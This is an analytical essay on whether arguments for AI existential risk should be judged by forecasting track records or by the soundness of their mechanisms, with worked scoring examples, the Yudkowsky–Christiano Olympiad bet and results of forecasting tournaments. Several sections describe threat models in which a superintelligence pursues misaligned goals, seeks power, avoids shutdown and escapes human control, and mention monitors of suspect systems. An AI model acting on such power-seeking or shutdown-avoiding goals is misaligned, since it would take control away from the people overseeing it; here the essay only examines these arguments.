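# Should AI risk arguments be judged by forecast accuracy or by the soundness of their mechanisms?

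## The dispute and the kinds of claim it involves

Since the early 2000s, a small but influential group of writers has argued that artificial intelligence, once it becomes much more capable than people, could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Most of their arguments describe what would happen if someone built a certain kind of system, or what such systems tend to do, without giving a date. Nobody has built these systems, so the arguments can't be judged simply by counting correct and incorrect predictions, and people disagree about how to judge them instead.

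One camp wants to judge AI risk arguments by forecasting records. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compares some AI theorists to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. On this view, people earn standing as forecasters by registering forecasts beforehand, wording them so that everyone can agree whether the event happened, attaching probabilities, and making enough of them to rule out luck. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about theories. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields predictions only about enormously powerful future machines and none about the machines people can examine now.

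The other camp thinks AI risk arguments should be judged by their premises and steps. A reader can check these even when the argument is about conditions nobody has yet observed, and regardless of how well its author has forecast other things. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of a 2025 book on the danger from AI, is an example. The reviewer sets aside the authors' personalities and the politics around them, says that only the truth of the central claim matters, and goes through the premises one at a time.

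### The argument and the people behind it

The classic argument is roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can, and progress has no obvious reason to stop at the human level, so they may end up with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would have goals, if only in the sense that it would keep steering towards some outcome and working around obstacles, because long, difficult tasks require this. Those goals would probably differ from the ones its developers intended (a problem called misalignment), because current training methods shape outward behaviour but give developers no reliable way to instil a chosen goal or check that a system has it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, and harder to reach after being switched off, so agents with very different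 goals would seek some of the same means. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. People would be an obstacle to such a system, and if it were capable enough, they would permanently lose control of it.

*The Problem*, a statement by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows this reasoning and concludes that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided about whether extinction would follow.

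Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, but soon began warning against building one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shares most of the credit with Yudkowsky for developing these concerns, wrote a book about them, *Superintelligence* (2014). The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether advanced AI would arrive in one sudden local jump. A volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues preserves the debate. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

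Yudkowsky is also the person whose record critics most often examine. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected several of his failed or overconfident predictions, and admitted he had picked the bad ones on purpose. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's arguments are well worth reading, but he objects to deference, which here means adopting Yudkowsky's level of alarm because it is his rather than because of the arguments for it.

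### What people mean by a prediction

A good deal of the quarrel comes from the word "prediction", which covers statements that behave very differently under test.

A **point forecast** is a prediction, usually with a probability, that a specified event will happen by a specified date. Finding out whether the event happens by then requires only waiting.

A **conditional forecast** gives the probability of B if A happens, without claiming that A will happen. A is called the antecedent. For example, MIRI's research leadership puts human extinction at upward of 90% likely if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. If governments mount such a response, nobody will be able to check that number directly.

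A **structural claim** describes causal relations that are meant to hold when circumstances or policies change. A conditional forecast doesn't need to describe such relations. "If the barometer falls, expect rain" is a good conditional forecast, even though pushing the needle down with a finger won't bring rain. Someone who explains rain by the behaviour of air and moisture is making a structural claim, and should be able to say what would happen if either were different.

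A **tendency claim** says that a cause pushes towards an outcome which other causes may block. The Cold Takes post *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". The condition in brackets makes this partly a tendency claim, so a world with good countermeasures and no disaster is no evidence against it. The word "likely" adds a rough probability of disaster if nobody intervenes, which a bare tendency claim does not give.

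A **mechanism** is the set of parts and causal steps said to produce an outcome. Proponents cite it to explain why B should follow from A, and the same mechanism can be used to support claims of all four kinds.

### What makes a mechanism sound

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This standard is demanding, and applying it takes no forecasting. The Argument's reviewer finds three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length in their book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer also finds two premises that they rely on but barely defend: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term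 goals beyond that, and that it makes no sense to wait for further warning signs. Without the premise about goals, "everyone dies" does not follow from "someone builds a superintelligence", even if all three explicit premises are true.

A causal argument must also show that the effects it describes are large enough to support its conclusion. Superior intelligence may well lead to greater power, for example, but how much greater is an open question. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, grants that a superintelligence might speed up science a great deal through better simulations and fuller use of existing data. Kraus doubts that this would make it easy to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, particularly for a system only moderately beyond human ability. Other factors would also limit a system's power, such as tighter laboratory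 security or cheap AI monitors that read everything a suspect system writes.

Another kind of claim concerns whether a pattern holds under new conditions. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave an example he often uses. In the environment where humans evolved, a liking for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily, but it stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument against optimists who point to how helpful current AI systems are. Kraus reports that they see an AI which people can test without risking their lives as "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, and that they compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its trials on Earth.

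The requirement also applies to the pessimists. They cite evolution as a precedent for training that produces unintended desires, so the relation they see in evolution must also hold in machine learning. Barnett and colleagues argue that it does not. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which doesn't contain what an animal learns in its lifetime. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think human learning is the closer parallel, and a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will quite predictably come to condemn it.

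In this dispute, a mechanism is sound if its steps follow logically, its premises are true, its effects are large enough to outweigh whatever opposes them, and its causal relations still hold in the conditions the argument is about.

### Six claims and what would count against them

In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". This is a point forecast without a probability, and it was refuted when 2011 arrived without the technology. The passage Garfinkel quotes also contains a different type of claim, that civilisation will go on changing until it either creates superintelligence or destroys itself. This claim has no deadline, so no particular year could count against it.

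The second claim comes from a bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at better than 16%. This is also a point forecast. Although it is much better specified than the nanotechnology forecast, it would have been less discredited if the event had not happened, because someone who says 16% expects no gold about five times in six. Showing that a forecaster's 16% is a bad estimate takes many such forecasts, or a rival who gave a different number.

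In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a small team reaches some deep insights and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. The scenario sounds like a forecast but has no date, and it rests on the structural claim that insight limits progress far more than computing power or data do. The scenario would be wrong if superhuman AI emerged over years from large organisations with rivals close behind. Evidence can bear on the structural claim sooner. Garfinkel thinks the central role of computing power and data in recent AI already counts heavily against that claim, but he lists the case among the "somewhat disputable" ones because the outcome is still open.

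One tendency claim is that AI systems will seek resources unless something prevents them. A chatbot that doesn't seek resources is weak evidence against this claim, because it may lack the ability or any long-term goal, or its developers may have trained the behaviour away. Better evidence would be a range of systems that competently pursue long-term goals, have useful resources within reach and face no countermeasures, but still leave the resources alone. Critics have a fair point about the word "unless". If proponents name the preventing causes only after seeing the result, no result could count against the claim, so they need to list those causes beforehand. MIRI makes a related prediction that can be tested without building a superintelligence. Its researchers expect AI systems to look more goal-oriented as they get better at long tasks, and cite OpenAI's o1 model as more tenacious than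 its predecessors. If later systems became much better at such tasks without becoming more tenacious, that would count against the mechanism.

The fifth claim, that human values are too complex to specify correctly for an AI, is structural and describes a difficulty rather than predicting an event. The evidence needed to refute it depends on what "specify" means. If it means writing down a goal that a very powerful system could pursue to the limit without harming something people care about, a critic has to produce such a goal or give a convincing reason to think one is within reach. If it means getting a machine to recognise what people value, a language model that reliably judges hard cases as thoughtful people do would be strong evidence against the claim. MIRI treats getting an AI to *adopt* a given goal as a separate and more fundamental problem, and the same language model would be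 much weaker evidence about that. People disagree about which of these the early writers meant.

The last claim is the thesis of the 2025 book. It is conditional and backed by a causal explanation, and its authors hold it with near certainty. Yudkowsky has gone further in conversation. According to Kraus, he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure adds a forecast that someone will build the AI the thesis describes. The book's long story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world is not part of the claim, since the online *Resources for Part II* says the scenario "isn't a prediction".

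If someone builds a superintelligence by roughly current methods and people survive, that would directly refute the thesis. If everyone died, nobody would be left to record the result. The thesis is narrower than the title suggests, so a harmless superintelligence built by some quite different method would not refute it. Collier points out that the book presents the opacity of trained networks as a reason for alarm, yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. If the danger never depended on the method, improvements to current methods should reassure him very little, and it becomes harder to say which discovery would.

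Without the direct test, evidence has to address the individual steps of the argument. Kraus singles out one step, the supposed clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI too strong to stop, for which the book gives no clear reason. Kraus and Collier would both consider the thesis seriously weakened if capabilities rose gradually and alignment techniques kept working from one generation to the next. Collier reports that Yudkowsky denies his arguments depend on a fast jump.

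## How forecasts are scored and what a score shows

We can eventually see whether the event in a point forecast happened, but a forecaster who gave it a 16% chance was neither right nor wrong. Researchers therefore score the probability itself, usually with one of two formulas.

The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

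$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

The **logarithmic score** depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

$$L = -\log_2(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

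Lower scores are better here too, and they are measured in bits. A forecaster who gave 50% to what happened scores one bit, and one who gave it 25% scores two. With either formula, a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

Both formulas are **proper scoring rules**, which means that forecasters expect the best score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of an event is $q$ but reports $p$. Her expected Brier score is

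$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She cannot control the last term, and the squared term is smallest when $p = q$. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is $-q\log_2 p - (1-q)\log_2(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ has the same sign as $p - q$, so the penalty falls until $p$ reaches $q$, then rises.

Many scoring rules that look reasonable fail this test. If a contest penalized people by the absolute difference between $p$ and $o$, someone who believed the probability was 16% would expect a penalty of $0.16 + 0.68p$, which she would minimize by reporting 0%.

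The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, differ mostly in how they treat very small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 13.3 bits, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinite penalty. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for forecasts of extinction.

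### Calibration and telling cases apart

A forecaster has good **calibration** if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. She can achieve this while knowing very little. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. If she says 30% every morning, she has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of those days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. His calibration is also perfect, but he can partly tell wet days from dry ones, so he gets a better Brier score of 0.15.

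A third forecaster says 40% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one. Her calibration is poor, since it always rains when she says 40%. She still scores 0.136, better than either colleague, because she always gives wet days a higher chance of rain than dry ones.

So an average Brier score combines two abilities, and it also depends on how hard the questions were. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts, addressed this when it examined its own record on AI. Critics had called its performance on yes-or-no questions "near chance". Metaculus answered that they could get that result only by picking a small subset of its questions or by reading its Brier score in a questionable way. A score of 0.21 is poor for someone forecasting rain where it rains half the time, and no better than forecasting the base rate in the example above, but it might be excellent on questions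 that nobody else can answer.

### What counts as a track record

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the forecaster Jotto999 sets four requirements that follow fairly directly from the formulas. A forecast must include a number, which supplies $p$, and people must be able to agree whether the event happened, which supplies $o$. Forecasts must be registered beforehand so that forecasters can't choose which ones to remember. There must also be more than a few forecasts, because a score based on only a few mostly reflects luck.

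Jotto999 wrote the post because Yudkowsky had mocked the Metaculus forecasters for updating slowly and predictably on AI, but had posted no forecasts of his own for comparison. Yudkowsky had said he considers naming particular years "cognitively harmful" and fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at this with practice, and asked how Yudkowsky would find out that his intuitions were bad if he never tested them.

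One objection is that hardly anyone has a significant forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, commented on the same post that he thinks his forecasts of human-level AI are better than the typical Metaculus one, but that he doesn't have much of a record either because most of the relevant questions haven't resolved. David Manheim, reviewing the post later, thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky. He said that relatively few people in the community around these debates have a significant record, though that community does far better than most. If so, the lack of a record leaves Yudkowsky's boast unsupported but doesn't distinguish him from most of his critics, who would have no more support for a similar boast.

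Manheim argues that because experts forecast poorly, expertise and argument shouldn't count, on their own, as strong reasons to accept claims that forecasts implicitly dispute. His argument holds only if the forecasters are good at the kind of question in dispute. Jotto999 concedes that people who are well calibrated on three-year AI questions might do no better than chance on thirty-year ones, but expects that anyone who does well on thirty-year questions could at least manage three-year ones.

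### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would resolve soon, and found it surprisingly difficult. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely to him if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but on any terms he could think of, Yudkowsky could collect only when the world was close to ending.

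Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. In this yearly contest, the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Christiano agreed that the bet had resolved yes.

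The natural way to compare two forecasters on one question is the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability one gave to the actual result divided by the probability the other gave it. Here it is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. By this measure, someone who had trusted the two men equally beforehand would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. That ratio is smaller because both men thought gold unlikely, so a "no" would have surprised neither.

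| | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, gold (what happened) | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Brier score, no gold | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic penalty, gold (what happened) | 3.64 bits | 2.64 bits |
| Logarithmic penalty, no gold | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits |

Both scores are bad. A person who knew nothing and said 50% would have beaten both men easily. A commenter on Christiano's post did beat them by saying 30%, which scored 0.49 and gained nearly a bit on Yudkowsky. The commenter offered no theory of intelligence and, when asked why, called the forecast "just an intuition" that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but said it was probably for different reasons. A higher probability earned a better score, whatever the reasoning behind it.

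Christiano invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability, but he stayed at 16%. At 32%, he would have scored better, gaining two bits from the gold, but he would have risked losing about 0.44 bits if it didn't come.

One bit is also weak evidence. If one forecaster says 8% and another says 16% on a series of unrelated questions, and such events happen 16% of the time, the second forecaster gains on average only about 0.05 bits per question and needs nearly ninety questions to reach odds of 20 to 1. When a commenter objected that doubling anyone's weight after a single bet was far too strong, Christiano mostly agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people want to know whose model of the world is right.

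### What Christiano said the bet would show

Christiano said in advance how he would change his mind if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and raise it from 30% to 50% for a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI's power of the kind Yudkowsky had long expected. Each shift amounts to about one bit of evidence. He would also take the loss as some evidence that his own error bars were too narrow and that the future is hard to predict, as Yudkowsky believed.

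Christiano then listed what the bet wouldn't settle, which covers most of what he and Yudkowsky argue about. He called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test whether extrapolating trends works, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. It also couldn't show much about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields, because few people had invested in this one. He thought plenty of other questions would bear on these issues, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't managed to find one on which their forecasts differed.

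The mix of problems on the exam makes the gold even less informative. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that a medal for a language model would show better proof-writing, but that evidence of creative problem-solving would be the most interesting result. Afterwards, it published *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The exam normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had five easy to medium problems and one that the coach of the American team rated "brutal". The systems solved the five easier ones, which were no harder than problems AI could already solve.

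In the comments in 2022, Christiano explained that with four attempts, one of the exams would quite likely be easy for a machine, and that this possibility accounted for most of his probability of gold. He was more confident that the *hardest* Olympiad problems were very hard for machines. He described the route to gold fairly well but still got the worse score, because the probability he gave was too low.

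Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by contrast, puts more weight on how the companies won gold. The companies say they used general language models that worked in ordinary prose within the contest's time limits, whereas Google's 2024 entry was more specialised. That does seem like news about AI, but neither forecaster had given a probability for it, so it doesn't affect the score.

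### How a definition decided a score

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve "the single hardest problem" in one of the same four contests. He would have preferred to pick the problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. The rule was to use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would be used instead.

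Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two of the company's systems had together solved four of that year's problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. A discussion under the heading *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024) identifies the hardest as problem 6. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's exception the problem that counted was problem 3, which the systems had failed to solve.

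Even without the exception, the time limits would have excluded the result, because DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. If neither restriction had applied, an event that Christiano had put at 4% would have happened, and his Brier score on it would have been 0.92. His actual score is 0.0016, because the 2025 contest was also resolved in his favor. That year, problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so the usual choice of problem 6 stood, and neither company's system solved it.

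I'd be wrong to call this a trick, and nobody did.

Christiano set the rule more than two years before the 2024 exam and admitted at the time that any mechanical definition of "hardest" would be noisy. Commenters disagreed about whether his version was harder or easier to satisfy than winning gold. The wording that makes a forecast possible to score can also make it a less accurate statement of the belief behind it. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so the result counts only toward Christiano's own record and can't give a likelihood ratio between the two.

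### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a larger test from June to October 2022, a tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods, usually on politics and economics. Both groups forecast dozens of short-run questions and the chance of global disaster by 2100, discussed their reasons in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

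The organisers couldn't score the long-run forecasts against outcomes, because nobody will know the outcomes for decades. Instead, they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This method produces scores immediately, but they measure how well someone knows the group's opinion, which is useful only if that opinion is close to the truth.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, where the median forecast of extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the difference may reflect a general outlook rather than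 a judgement about AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Participants have offered some mundane reasons. Several found written comment threads slow and tiring, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks unusually seriously.

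### Did the accurate forecasters agree about the risk?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), reading long texts (QuALITY), and the Olympiad. The figures are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

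| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. Even Christiano, who put the chance at 8% and lost his bet, did better on the Olympiad than the superforecasters. The four results aren't independent, because much the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them, and anyone who underestimated it once was likely to do so every time. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, or six bits.

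Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate, partly because the experts were more over-optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The AI questions alone would rank the two groups in the opposite order from the climate technology questions alone.

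Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Such rules do well under those conditions, and accuracy under them is weak evidence of how well anyone would handle a sudden change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

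The finding that matters most for AI risk is that short-run accuracy was not linked to long-run beliefs. The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a reader can't use this tournament to side with the better forecasters on extinction, because the better forecasters don't lean either way.

This doesn't refute Jotto999's argument that people who forecast well over thirty years will mostly be people who can forecast well over three. Testing that would require comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, and the long-run questions haven't resolved yet. The differences in skill among participants were also small, which makes any real correlation harder to detect. A simpler reason the short-run questions provided so little evidence is that people on both sides gave similar answers.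 The organisers found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one, and either outcome provides zero bits of evidence about which group is right.

Other evidence also suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but it ranks them differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had the best calibration, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins. Working close to the research did not guarantee an accurate forecast. In 2021 Steinhardt had his doctoral student Alexander Wei predict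 AI's score on the MATH benchmark for July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025, Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The review recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would soon show who is good at forecasting AI capabilities. The 2022 tournament did not settle whether that skill extends to forecasting what very capable AI would do to people, and its next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

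### Can anyone calibrate a probability of extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should stop using probability estimates of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, so a probability needs some justification before it can guide policy. An insurer can justify one by counting past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. For extinction by AI, nobody has comparable past cases or a theory as good as the astronomer's. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider a percentage based on it to be speculation that looks more precise than it is.

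When an event doesn't happen, forecasters who gave it different small probabilities get nearly the same score. If humanity survives to 2100, the median superforecaster's 1% forecast of extinction will beat the median expert's 6% on a logarithmic score by log₂(0.99/0.94), or about a thirteenth of a bit. A forecaster could in principle show skill with small probabilities on other questions, but distinguishing someone who says 1% from someone who says 0.1% at odds of 20 to 1 would take over 300 independent cases in which the event didn't happen.

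Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. A staff member thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, since experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as a commenter replied, even an effect a thousand times smaller would greatly change the estimates.

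Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who run forecasting tournaments, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

One reply is that forecasts are useful even if nobody can calibrate them, because they show where people disagree and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on a follow-up with 22 participants, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants then searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their views most. They could do this without assuming either figure was a good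 estimate.

The better reply is to question the policy conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI as Normal Technology, accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but asks how anyone can then be confident in that conclusion. Englander doesn't claim that uncertainty favours restrictions, and is happy for governments to prefer policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. But some choices don't fit that description, and leaving AI development alone is also a choice, which makes sense only if the danger is small enough. An official who rejects both the 3% and the 0.38% estimates still has to judge whether it is, using only the arguments about how AI might cause a disaster.

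## Scoring forecasts of the form "if A, then B"

Officials often need forecasts about AI that are conditional, such as what would happen if companies built a superintelligence or if governments paused its development. The Brier and logarithmic scores work for conditional forecasts too, but only when A happens. If governments never pause development, a forecast of what would follow a pause can't be scored.

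Most conditional forecasts about drastic AI policies will probably be void because their conditions won't be met. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up exchange between worried and sceptical participants. The median worried participant gave a six-month pause by 2030 a 5% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 3%. Participants also forecast the risk of catastrophe if the pause happened, though few can have expected that forecast to be scored. If A happens one time in twenty, a forecaster has to make twenty conditional forecasts, on average, to get one scored. Telling an 8% forecaster from a 16% one took nearly ninety ordinary questions, so it would take about 1,800 conditional ones.

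A forecast of the form "if A, then B" can be scored only if A happens, which can make a forecaster's record misleading when A doesn't happen at random. Governments, for example, would pause AI for a reason, perhaps because of alarming test results, so forecasts about the effects of a pause would mostly be scored in worlds where AI is unusually dangerous. A forecaster could have an excellent record in those worlds and still know little about what a pause would do where AI is less dangerous.

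### Observing a pause and imposing one

Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous and half are safe, and a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe in both.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 30% | 2% |

If someone learns only that governments have paused, there is an 80% chance that she lives in a dangerous world. If she learns that they haven't, the chance is 20%. The correct forecasts are therefore

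$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{pause}) = 0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 16.2\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no pause}) = 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 7.6\%$$

Catastrophe is more than twice as likely after a pause as without one, even though pausing lowers the risk in every case. The forecasts for "if there is a pause" and "if there is no pause" are both perfectly accurate, but an official who used them to decide whether to pause would refuse.

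The official needs to know what would happen if she imposed a pause without knowing which kind of world she was in. Statisticians write this as P(catastrophe | do(pause)). Imposing a pause doesn't make the world any more dangerous, so the two kinds of world keep their equal weights:

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{do(pause)}) = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 10.5\%$$

The same sum without a pause gives 16%, so the pause cuts the risk by about a third.

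A proper scoring rule gives the first pair of numbers a better expected score. Someone who forecast 10.5% for worlds with a pause would expect to score slightly worse than someone who forecast 16.2%, and more data would only make the difference clearer. This is the intended result, because the rule scores forecasts of what people will observe.

The same gap appears in medicine. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials of vitamin D suggest a small benefit at most.

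In the pause example, anyone who could tell dangerous worlds from safe ones could correct the forecasts by comparing pausing with not pausing separately in each kind of world. Outside the example, a forecaster has to work out why governments pause and which of their reasons also affect the risk. That requires a causal account, and a good score on conditional forecasts doesn't show that the account is right.

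Forecasts by real people have the same ambiguity. The median worried participant in the 2023 exchange put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 9% if the six-month pause happened and 21.75% if it didn't. The gap isn't necessarily an endorsement of pausing, because Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were also counting what the event would reveal about the world. A pause may be a sign that people are taking the danger seriously in many other ways. The effect can also run the other way, as in the example above. New AI regulations might reduce risk and still be a bad sign, because governments might pass them only after something frightening had happened.

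### Decision markets

Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In 1999 Hanson described "decision markets", with a separate market for each action a decision-maker might take. The decision-maker picks the action whose prices forecast the best outcome and refunds the bets in the other markets. Hanson later called government by this method "futarchy".

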